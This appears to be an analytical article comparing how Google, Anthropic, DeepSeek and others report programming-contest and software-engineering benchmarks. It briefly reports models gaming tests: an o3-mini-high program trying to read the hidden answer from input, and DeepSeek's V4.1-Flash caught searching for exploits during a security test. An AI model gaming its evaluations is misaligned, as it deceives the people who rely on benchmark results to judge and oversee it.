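On these assumptions, about 18 lost answers would be enough to explain why Opus 4.6 scored below Gemini 3 Pro, but it would take 111 to explain its gap with Deep Think. The chart is therefore good evidence that Deep Think was far ahead of Opus 4.6 on contest problems without tools, but only weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6. The chart also doesn't show which model is better at other kinds of programming. In Google's own figures, Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, 80.8% to 76.2%.

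Some of the 943-point gap between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro comes from a newer model rather than longer thinking. The upgraded Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hadn't yet announced, and the chart has no column that would show how much the newer model contributed.

Google attributed the missing GPT-5.2 score to "persistent CloudFlare timeouts" on OpenAI's interface. Cloudflare relays traffic between users and online services, and it can cut off a request that waits too long for a reply. The explanation is plausible, because Google was using GPT-5.2's highest reasoning setting, where waits are longest, but it is incomplete. Google also ran GPT-5.2 itself on the mathematics, physics and chemistry olympiads, and did obtain scores. Those have only 18 problems in total, compared with 222 for Codeforces, so repeating failed requests there would have been much less work. ByteDance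 and Sakana AI had both run GPT-5.2 on contest problems, though perhaps at lower settings. Google could have reported a score from a lower setting and labelled it.

Google's next launch table suggests that the company wasn't hiding an embarrassing comparison. That table gives GPT-5.2 a rating of 2393 on a different contest benchmark, 46 points below Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2's Codeforces score had been in the same region, Deep Think would still have led. The dash is more informative than most blank cells, because a reader can infer from it that Google attempted the comparison and didn't finish it. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 did badly or that OpenAI refused to take part.

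### Gemini 3.1 Pro and LiveCodeBench Pro

A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text of the announcement, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, cites a score on ARC-AGI-2 and mentions no contest. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), does include a contest result, but it is an Elo of 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, not a Codeforces rating. Google had also used that benchmark when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

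| Launch | Contest measure | New model | Earlier Gemini | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 2439 | 1775 (2.5 Pro) | 2243 (GPT-5.1) | 1418 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Codeforces | 3455 | 2512 (3 Pro Preview) | blank (GPT-5.2) | 2352 (Opus 4.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 2887 | 2439 (3 Pro) | 2393 (GPT-5.2) | blank (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) |

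Deep Think's table has a contest score for Anthropic's model but none for OpenAI's. The table for 3.1 Pro, published within a week, has a score for OpenAI's model but none for Anthropic's or for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's newer coding model. The card gives no reason for these blanks, and neither table lets a reader compare the three companies' latest models on one contest measure.

Google's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes benchmarks on which rival models did better. The blogger thezvi credits Google for this in a review of the launch, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, noting that Opus 4.6 came out ahead on some of them. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on expert work, Opus 4.6 scored 1606 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1317. GPT-5.3-Codex leads on SWE-bench Pro. Since Google published these results, it is less likely to have left out a contest score merely because it was unflattering.

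Zheng and colleagues, who included olympiad medallists, started LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025 to challenge claims that models had overtaken elite programmers. They assembled 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and their qualifying contests. They collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online, and planned to keep adding new ones. They classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. With one attempt per problem and no tools, o4-mini-high, the best model at the time, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

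The medallists also labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it needs. Models did well when a known technique or a careful derivation was enough, and badly when the solution depended on a single unexpected observation. On interactive problems, where the program has to send queries to the judge, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500. On one such problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer from the input instead of working it out.

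Zheng and colleagues chose ratings over plain percentages because topics differ so much in difficulty. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, but only 37% of those on segment trees, a more advanced data structure. The segment tree problems were about 850 points harder on average. Because ratings account for difficulty, the model's rating was much higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

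### Why 2887 and 3455 can't be compared

The first February table gives a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, and the second, a week later, gives 2887 for the same model with its ordinary thinking. The ratings also come from different problems and probably from different calculations, so the 568-point difference doesn't show that Gemini got worse. The LiveCodeBench Pro method in the 2025 paper includes a prior, which pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. Google doesn't say whether its Codeforces calculation has one.

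Gemini 3 Pro is the only model with a score on both measures, 2512 on Codeforces and 2439 on LiveCodeBench Pro. The 73-point difference isn't a reliable way to convert other models' scores, because one model isn't enough to tell whether the difference stays the same at higher ratings. A prior would widen it, because priors shift ratings most for models that solve nearly every problem. Gemini 3 Pro's November figure also appears unchanged in February, so Google may have copied it while testing the new model on a later set of problems.

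Even two LiveCodeBench Pro ratings may not be comparable. Zheng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1992 in 2025, while Google's table that November gave it 1775. Zheng and colleagues tested an experimental version from March on problems up to April, so a different version or newer problems could explain the 217-point difference. Google's later table for Gemini 4 includes no programming contest.

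## Anthropic's launches: software projects in place of contests

In its launch documents, Anthropic judges Claude's coding on software projects instead of programming contests. It had published no Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 4.6, so Google ran the model on Codeforces itself. Anthropic explained its emphasis on software projects in February 2025, when its models were well behind the leaders on contest problems. By September 2026, a Claude model ranked first on an independent contest leaderboard, but Anthropic's launch tables still included no programming contest.

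### The coding tests in Anthropic's documents

| Launch | Model | Main coding tests | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | announcement |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual; Terminal-Bench | system card |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual; Terminal-Bench 2.0 | system card |
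| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified and Pro; Terminal-Bench 2.1; FrontierCode | system card and announcement |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Frontier-Bench; CursorBench; an index of coding agents | announcement |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal; DeepSWE; FrontierCode 1.1; FrontierSWE v2; Terminal-Bench 4.0; CursorBench; ProgramBench | system card |
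| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | announcement |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0; FrontierSWE v2 | launch table |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its chapter on capabilities covers subjects as varied as theoretical physics, legal work and protein design, but no programming contests. The table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 14 benchmarks, none of which is a programming contest. Anthropic is therefore not simply moving its contest scores from the announcement to the longer document.

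Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from individual software projects rather than benchmarks. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the main coding examples are a tester's migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day and an attempt to speed up every page of a web application, which succeeded 39 times out of 40. These examples may persuade business customers, but readers can't compare them with a rival's score.

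When Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, Amazon, a partner that sells access to Claude, published a quote on its website that early customers had seen some of their biggest gains in "competition coding". This was the closest thing to a contest claim, but it was an impression from customers, with no rating that a reader could check.

Anthropic also drops software-project tests once they stop being useful. Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). Three months later, the system card for Fable 5.1 left out SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already stopped using. By November, Anthropic had removed every version of SWE-bench from its launch table.

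### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained its emphasis on software projects over contests in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the announcement of its first model with an extended thinking mode. It wrote that in developing its reasoning models it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to tasks that better reflect how businesses use language models. The same announcement introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand work to Claude from a terminal, so Anthropic was starting to sell a product for the kind of work it said it had prioritised.

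In this statement, Anthropic explains how it trained the model, but a company can train less for contests and still publish its scores. Training less for contests also tends to produce worse results, so in 2025 Anthropic may have had both its stated reason and a wish to avoid an unflattering comparison.

Anthropic named mathematics and computer science contests together, but a year later its system card for Opus 4.6 still had a section on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and no programming contest results. A general objection to contests can't explain this difference. Anthropic may have felt less need for a programming contest because SWE-bench already gave it a coding score that customers cared about.

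Anthropic's later documents still emphasize practical work but don't repeat the explanation. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) opens its results with "tests of real-world software engineering", and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) refers to "valuable software engineering tasks". The closest later statement is about mathematics. The Fable 5.1 card reports ArXivMath, which takes its questions from new research papers, and describes it as more realistic than contest or olympiad benchmarks. The card has no section on AIME.

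### How SWE-bench and FrontierCode work

A SWE-bench task starts from a problem that someone reported in a real open-source project and its maintainers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It can search the files, edit them and run programs. When it has finished, the testing software runs a selection of the project's tests on the edited code, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass. Some of these tests failed until the maintainers fixed the problem. Others already passed and catch repairs that break something else.

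A contest entrant starts with an empty file and a complete description of the task, whereas much of the work on SWE-bench is finding the right place in a large, unfamiliar codebase and working out what the issue report means. SWE-bench Pro makes this harder by using actively maintained projects and fixes that change many lines across several files. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design drawings to the issue reports.

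A project might reject a change that passes the tests because the code is hard to maintain or the model altered unrelated files. Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer could merge the model's work without editing it. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks, which maintainers of the projects wrote from real proposed changes. Hidden tests first check that the program works. Weighted criteria then cover the quality of the code. Another AI model judges some of these criteria, such as whether the change includes the required tests and avoids forbidden methods.

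Claude models have an effort setting, from low to "xhigh" and then "max", that controls how much they think and do before finishing. More effort normally raises a benchmark score, but Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode 1.1 at medium effort because of the rule about unrelated files. At higher settings, it sometimes added small changes nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these additions, but published scores from runs without it.

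| FrontierCode 1.1 | Fable 5.1, medium effort | Fable 5, xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Extended set | 63.6% | 64.9% |

A FrontierCode score needs its version and task set as much as a Codeforces rating needs its number of attempts. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gave Fable 5 a score of 29.3% at its launch in June, about half of what the same model scored on either set in the September card. The latest results, from the launch of Fable 5.2, use version 2.0:

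| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (xhigh) | 45.5% | 32.4% (xhigh) | 42.8% | 41.1% (medium) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 56.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

*Scores published by Anthropic, at each model's highest effort setting unless marked. Anthropic left its safety filters on for the Claude models.*

The gain of almost 17 points over Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0 may be somewhat overstated. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1's score at xhigh effort, but on version 1.1 that model scored lower at xhigh than at medium. If version 2.0 penalises extra changes as version 1.1 does, Fable 5.1's best score could be higher than 32.4%.

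Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over five runs at max effort. Anthropic gives 79.2% for Opus 5 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic took the OpenAI score from published results instead of running the test itself.

### Did the omission hide a weakness?

Vals AI ran its own version of LiveCodeBench on 143 models and model settings before archiving the leaderboard in September 2026. Its results track Claude's performance on contest problems over the period when Anthropic published nothing about them.

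| Launch | Claude model | Score | A rival of the period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet | 60.44% | OpenAI's o3-mini | 71.48% |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 73.00% | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 85.91% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 84.68% | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.48% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 90.52% | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.48% |

*LiveCodeBench scores from Vals AI. The first three Claude scores are with thinking switched on.*

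Claude was behind on contest problems in 2025. On Vals AI's board, thinking mode raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by less than four points, leaving it 11 points below o3-mini, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Sonnet 4.5 failed nearly twice as many problems as GPT-5. In Google's table for Gemini 3 Pro, which used the harder LiveCodeBench Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 825 points above Sonnet 4.5. Google had an interest in that comparison, but Vals AI, which had none, also found a large gap. Anthropic would have had good reason to keep contests out of its tables that year, whether or not it thought they were relevant.

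The gap had narrowed by February 2026. Google rated Opus 4.6 at 2352 on Codeforces, far below Deep Think but only 160 points below the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Vals AI also found Opus 4.6 slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, at 84.68% against 86.41%. Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't include Deep Think, so it can't confirm the much larger gap between Deep Think and Opus 4.6 in Google's chart.

Poor scores are an unlikely reason for Anthropic to have left contests out of its later launches. Fable 5 and Opus 5 held the top two places on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench board until two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, took first and third and moved them down to second and fourth. Anthropic could also have run the benchmark itself. Fable 5.1 used about 5,800 tokens (word fragments) per problem, so a thousand problems would cost roughly $300 even at Anthropic's own list price for output. If Anthropic had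 avoided contests only because it did badly on them, it would probably have published its LiveCodeBench score.

The ranking exaggerates small differences in score, though. With about a thousand problems and a score near 90%, the standard error is close to one percentage point. Fable 5.1 is first, but it leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 1.04 points, and the top eight models are all within 2.5 points of each other. Opus 4.6 fell to 38th place with a score less than six points below the leader's. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

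The leaderboard evidently can't rank the best models by their ability on very hard contest problems. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol in 52nd place with 82.60%, below OpenAI's much older o3 and one place below its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI described as comparable to GPT-5.6 beat every human finalist in AtCoder's algorithm division, though it had a harness and extra computation.

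Contamination could also have raised the recent scores. The problems on Vals AI's board date from May 2023 to 2025, and Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, so the model may have trained on them. Later models from other companies have the same advantage, so contamination would affect the comparison with 3.7 Sonnet more than the one with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The change in rank is good evidence that Claude caught up on contest problems of ordinary difficulty. It doesn't show how Claude would do on Codeforces problems rated above 3000, where Anthropic could still have had a disappointing result. Other independent tests add little evidence about this. On Vals AI's olympiad leaderboard, Google and OpenAI shared first place in November 2026. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* combines ten tests, none of them a programming contest.

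By then, Anthropic also had a practical reason to prefer project tests. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, Claude's score rose by less than six points on LiveCodeBench but by almost 28 on SWE-bench Pro, from 53.4% (longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*) to 81.2%. A launch table has to show customers why they should pay for the new model, and the SWE-bench Pro scores did this far better. This matters less for Codeforces, where a tester can always add harder problems.

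### Whether project tests favour Anthropic

Anthropic makes money from programmers who use Claude on their projects, so it benefits when readers treat project tests as the main measure of coding ability. Some of the companies that make these tests are also its customers. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it quoted praise from Cognition and from Cursor, which makes a code editor. It now cites Cognition's FrontierCode and Cursor's CursorBench. There is no evidence that either company designed its test to suit Claude, but tasks taken from Cursor's users may resemble the work Anthropic trained Claude to do for those users.

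A more concrete problem is that the models ran in different harnesses. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its own models in a stripped-down mode of Claude Code, but took GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the public leaderboard, where the model used Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent tool. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. This comparison may suit a customer who intends to buy the model and the tool together, but it is less useful for judging which model is better, because part of the gap could come from the tools.

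Anthropic's 87.6% on ProgramBench can't be compared with a score from the standard version, because Anthropic changed the test. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code it can't see. Anthropic removed the six-hour time limit and dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden tests. That is a sensible reason for dropping them, and Anthropic disclosed both changes.

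Outsiders have repeated some of the tests, which is the best reply to the objection. The public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 51.8%, where Anthropic reported 52.3%, and Fable 5 at 44.5%, where Anthropic reported 42.0%. Proximal, the company behind FrontierSWE, used its own harness to run every model in September, and Fable 5.1 still led with 0.57 out of 1, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. Cursor measured the CursorBench scores itself. Claude's lead in September did not depend on Claude Code, at least on long software projects.

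Anthropic also publishes results in which its new model scores lower than another model. In the Fable 5.2 table, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. In the Fable 5.1 card, the older Opus 5 scores higher on two of the three SWE-bench versions. These results make it less likely that Anthropic picks tests purely because Claude wins them, but they can't rule that out for contests, where Anthropic has published no results.

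Contests also have harness problems, such as o3's 1,162 programs per problem, but they are easier to grade because a contest specifies exactly what output the program must produce. The hidden tests in DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written software tasks, often fit only one reference solution. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures and found valid solutions that the tests had rejected, for example because the model had added checks on the input. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but Wang and colleagues reported the same type of flaw across many benchmarks.

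### Safety filters in tests of the Fable models

When outsiders test Fable 5 on programming contests to fill the gap in Anthropic's tables, an older model may answer some of their requests, which was not a problem with earlier Claude models. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone and has strict safety filters, and as Mythos, which has looser filters and is only for approved users. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that separate AI systems screen each request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

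Testers usually connect through the programming interface, where a flagged request got no answer unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. They had to either count the refusal as a failure or credit Fable 5 with another model's work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI published scores for both methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Across Vals AI's whole index, the choice changed the score by only 0.22 points.

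The filters affect some coding tests more than others. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scores 80.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes computational biology, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. That gap is about twice its standard error, so the filters probably account for much of it.

Few contest problems involve biology or hacking, so the filters should rarely block them. But a few refusals could change the order at the top of a saturated leaderboard. If Fable 5.1 refused one LiveCodeBench problem in a hundred and each refusal counted as a failure, it would lose about 0.9 points, nearly its whole lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 would answer the refused problems, and Fable 5.1 would lose almost nothing because Opus 4.8 solves 87.82% of the benchmark.

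The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all requests to the model for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. This rule is less of a problem for programming contests, since their problems become public as soon as the round starts.

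## DeepSeek and other open-weight developers that still publish contest results

Developers of open-weight models kept publishing programming contest results while OpenAI and Anthropic left them out of their launch tables. LiveCodeBench was the benchmark these developers highlighted most often in 2025. DeepSeek has reported contest results since 2024 and has rated several rival models whose makers published no rating.

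### DeepSeek's results from 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek reported results on contest problems before it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reported 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, level with GPT-4o, and covered problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Six months later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave Codeforces results as percentiles, 51.6 for V3 and 20.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

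| Report | Model | Codeforces result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | percentile 51.6 |
| January 2025 | R1 | 2029 (1530 in a later report) |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | 2386 |
| December 2025 | V3.2-Speciale | 2701 |
| 2026, preview | V4-Flash | 3052 |
| 2026, preview | V4-Pro | 3206 |
| September 2026 | V4-Flash | 3289 |
| September 2026 | V4-Pro | 3348 |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | 3471 |

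*All V4 and V4.1 ratings are at maximum reasoning effort.*

DeepSeek reported both the 3206 and 3471 ratings itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 3206 for a preview of V4-Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 3471. The preview's model card, copied in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, had rows for Codeforces and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek released the final V4-Pro in August 2026. Its launch table, copied in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, lists ten benchmarks, none of which is Codeforces or LiveCodeBench.

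A month later, DeepSeek published a rating of 3348 for V4-Pro in the V4.1-Flash report. Nearly all the other V4-Pro scores there match the August release, so 3348 is almost certainly the final version's rating. DeepSeek may not have run the test until after the August launch, but either way the omission did not conceal a poor result. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* still lists 3206 for V4-Pro alongside newer scores from August, so anyone using such a compilation needs to check which version each number describes.

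DeepSeek's best results in named contests came from V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 with looser limits on how long it could reason. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model scored 492 out of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, enough for tenth place, and solved 10 of the 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals. DeepSeek ran both tests after the contests, without tools and within the submission limits. For each IOI problem, the model generated 500 programs. DeepSeek discarded those that failed the sample tests or came with a statement that the model could not solve the problem, then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. For the ICPC, DeepSeek started with 32 programs per problem. The ten solutions took 14 submissions, compared with 17 for Google's live entry.

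DeepSeek printed token counts beside the scores. V3.2-Speciale's longer reasoning used about 77,000 tokens per Codeforces problem, compared with 42,000 for the ordinary V3.2 and 22,000 for Gemini 3 Pro. V3.2-Speciale therefore needed more than three times as many tokens as Gemini, which DeepSeek rated 2708, to reach almost the same rating.

### How DeepSeek estimates a rating

DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-V4*. It collected 14 Division 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems in total, and estimated the rating as follows:

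1. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem.
2. DeepSeek drew ten of the 32 at random and put them in random order, as if a contestant had submitted them one after another. It judged them with tests that specialists had written.
3. For each solved problem, the model received a typical human score, by the rule that OpenAI had used for o3.
4. The total score determined the model's place among the human contestants, which DeepSeek converted into a rating with the Codeforces system.
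5. DeepSeek averaged the rating over all possible draws and orders, and then over the 14 contests.

Allowing ten submissions helps most on problems that the model seldom solves. If c of the 32 programs are correct, the chance that at least one of them is among the ten is

1 − C(32 − c, 10) / C(32, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Correct programs out of 32 | One random program is correct | At least one of ten is correct |
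|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6% | 53% |
| 4 | 13% | 80% |
| 8 | 25% | 97% |
| 16 | 50% | over 99.9% |

A model that solves a problem in one try out of four therefore gets credit for it nearly every time, minus a penalty for the failed attempts. This is still less generous than OpenAI's test of o3, which selected the ten most promising programs instead of drawing them at random. DeepSeek also can't gain points from a lucky submission order, because it averages over every order.

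The choice of contests still matters. If single-contest ratings vary as much as Quan and colleagues found, an average over 14 contests has a standard error of about 80 to 130 points. V4-Pro's rating of 3206 was only 38 points above the 3168 DeepSeek measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both models took the same contests, which cancels some of the noise, but the gap is probably still too small to show which is better. DeepSeek calls their performance comparable.

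### Why 3471 and 3455 can't be ranked

V4.1-Flash's rating of 3471 is higher than the 3455 that Google reported for Deep Think, but the ratings don't establish which model is better at contests. Google allowed one attempt per problem and probably calculated its rating from the problems' difficulty. When DeepSeek tested V4, it allowed ten attempts and calculated the rating from the model's place among human contestants. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says only that it used an "internal benchmark", so outsiders don't know whether the problems or the number of attempts had changed since V4.

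Several testers have rated the same models, and their results differ by far more than 16 points:

| Model | DeepSeek's rating | Nvidia's rating | Google's or OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2708 | 2440 | 2512 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 2701 | 2353 | |
| gpt-oss-120b, no tools | | 2320 | 2463 |

Nvidia's ratings come from *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which used 40 Division 1 and Division 2 rounds from January to July 2025. DeepSeek rated its own model 348 points higher than Nvidia did, but it also rated Google's model 268 points higher, so most of the difference probably comes from the method rather than favouritism. DeepSeek rated Gemini 3 Pro 196 points higher than Google did. If the same gap applied to V4.1-Flash, the model would score about 3275 under Google's method, well below Deep Think. The gap could easily differ at higher ratings, so 3275 is only an illustration.

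These outside tests also fill in some of the ratings that other companies left out. DeepSeek gave GPT-5 a rating of 2537 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rating of 1480. Claude's rating is consistent with the weakness that other testers found in 2025. GPT-5's is harder to interpret, because it lies between the 2706 that OpenAI advertised for o3 and the 2517 that o3 got with one attempt at a lower setting. GPT-5.4's rating of 3168 makes it unlikely that OpenAI was still avoiding Codeforces in 2026 because of weak results. Nvidia rated GPT-5.2, which has only a dash in Google's Deep Think chart, at 2590, 150 points above Gemini 3 Pro in the same test.

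DeepSeek has published Codeforces results for fewer rival models over time. Its Codeforces row covered three rivals in December 2025, two in the V4 report and none in the V4.1-Flash report, where the cells for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are blank.

### Open-weight and paid models from the same company

Google's launches show a similar contrast between open-weight and paid models. Google released the open-weight Gemma 4 models in April 2026, and the results table on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page includes only one coding test, LiveCodeBench. When Google later launched its paid Gemini 4 models, it reported no programming contest results.

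Timing could explain some of this, since Google still included LiveCodeBench Pro in the model card for the paid Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. OpenAI's August 2025 launches are a cleaner comparison, because the company published Codeforces ratings for the open-weight gpt-oss models but none for GPT-5 two days later. Both companies are American, so Chinese developers are not the only ones that report contest results for open-weight models.

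Model size may matter more than the licence. LiveCodeBench hardly separates the best models any more, but it still works well for small ones:

| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (previous generation) | 29.1% |

Google could use this benchmark to show a large improvement over Gemma 3 and clear differences between most of the new model sizes, but it could not do the same for a flagship model that already scores above 90%.

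### Kimi, GLM and Qwen

Other large Chinese developers include Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The tables that DeepSeek and Nvidia have published since December 2025 give LiveCodeBench scores for these model families more often than Codeforces ratings.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | blank | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0% | 2333 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
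| Kimi K2.6 | 89.6% | blank | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | no row | blank | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| GLM-5.1 | blank | blank | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.3 | no row | blank | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 83.6% | 2350 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |

*The LiveCodeBench scores cover slightly different periods.*

DeepSeek says it left some cells empty for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their APIs were overloaded. It does not explain the blank cells for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These blanks are poor evidence that Moonshot or Z.ai has stopped testing on contests, since they may only mean that DeepSeek found no published rating and did not measure one itself.

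Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra follows the same pattern. SemiAnalysis lists a LiveCodeBench score of 89.0% for the model but no Codeforces rating. One likely reason is that a Codeforces rating takes more work to produce than a LiveCodeBench score.

### Gold at the IOI with an open-weight model

OpenAI scored 533.29 at IOI 2025 with methods it did not fully disclose. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia tried to reach gold with a method that anyone could repeat, which they described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same problems after the olympiad, with the official graders and submission limit. The model scored 446.75, about eight points above the gold threshold. They published the work at a leading conference on language technology in July 2026.

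The GenCluster system handles each of the olympiad's 39 subtasks separately. For each subtask, the model writes 5,000 programs. Like OpenAI's o1-ioi, GenCluster then groups programs that give identical outputs, using 100 generated test inputs. The groups compete in a tournament, each represented by its program with the longest reasoning. Each group plays ten matches against random opponents, and in each match a language model reads the two programs and picks the better one. GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

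| How the 50 submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament | 446.75 |

The tournament scored almost 150 points more than random selection. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored lower than random selection, although DeepSeek reached 492 points with a similar rule and OpenAI reached gold with one on the 2024 problems. The similar rules likely worked because V3.2-Speciale and o3 produced correct programs more often, so a crude rule was enough to find them. DeepSeek also removed programs that failed the sample tests before applying its rule.

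Samadi and colleagues estimate that GenCluster needs about 7.3 billion tokens to write 195,000 programs, at roughly 37,000 tokens each, and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. V3.2-Speciale wrote 3,000 programs for the whole olympiad and scored 45 points more. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored 332.27. Its gold-medal score comes from a single run, so a repeat could fall below the threshold.

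Most open-weight models available at the time also could not reach gold. Samadi and colleagues tested four, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and only gpt-oss-120b could have reached the threshold, even if all 5,000 programs per subtask had been submitted.

### Why open-weight developers keep reporting contests

Contests are easy to grade automatically, and a model has few ways to cheat on them. When DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on software projects, it had to restrict internet access and delete the projects' version histories so that the model couldn't look up the answers. It still caught the model searching for exploits in a security test. Closed developers could run contests just as easily, so easy grading doesn't explain why open-weight developers in particular report them. DeepSeek also clearly has the resources for other tests, since it ran V4.1-Flash in eight harness configurations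 on two agentic benchmarks, with up to 500 steps per task.

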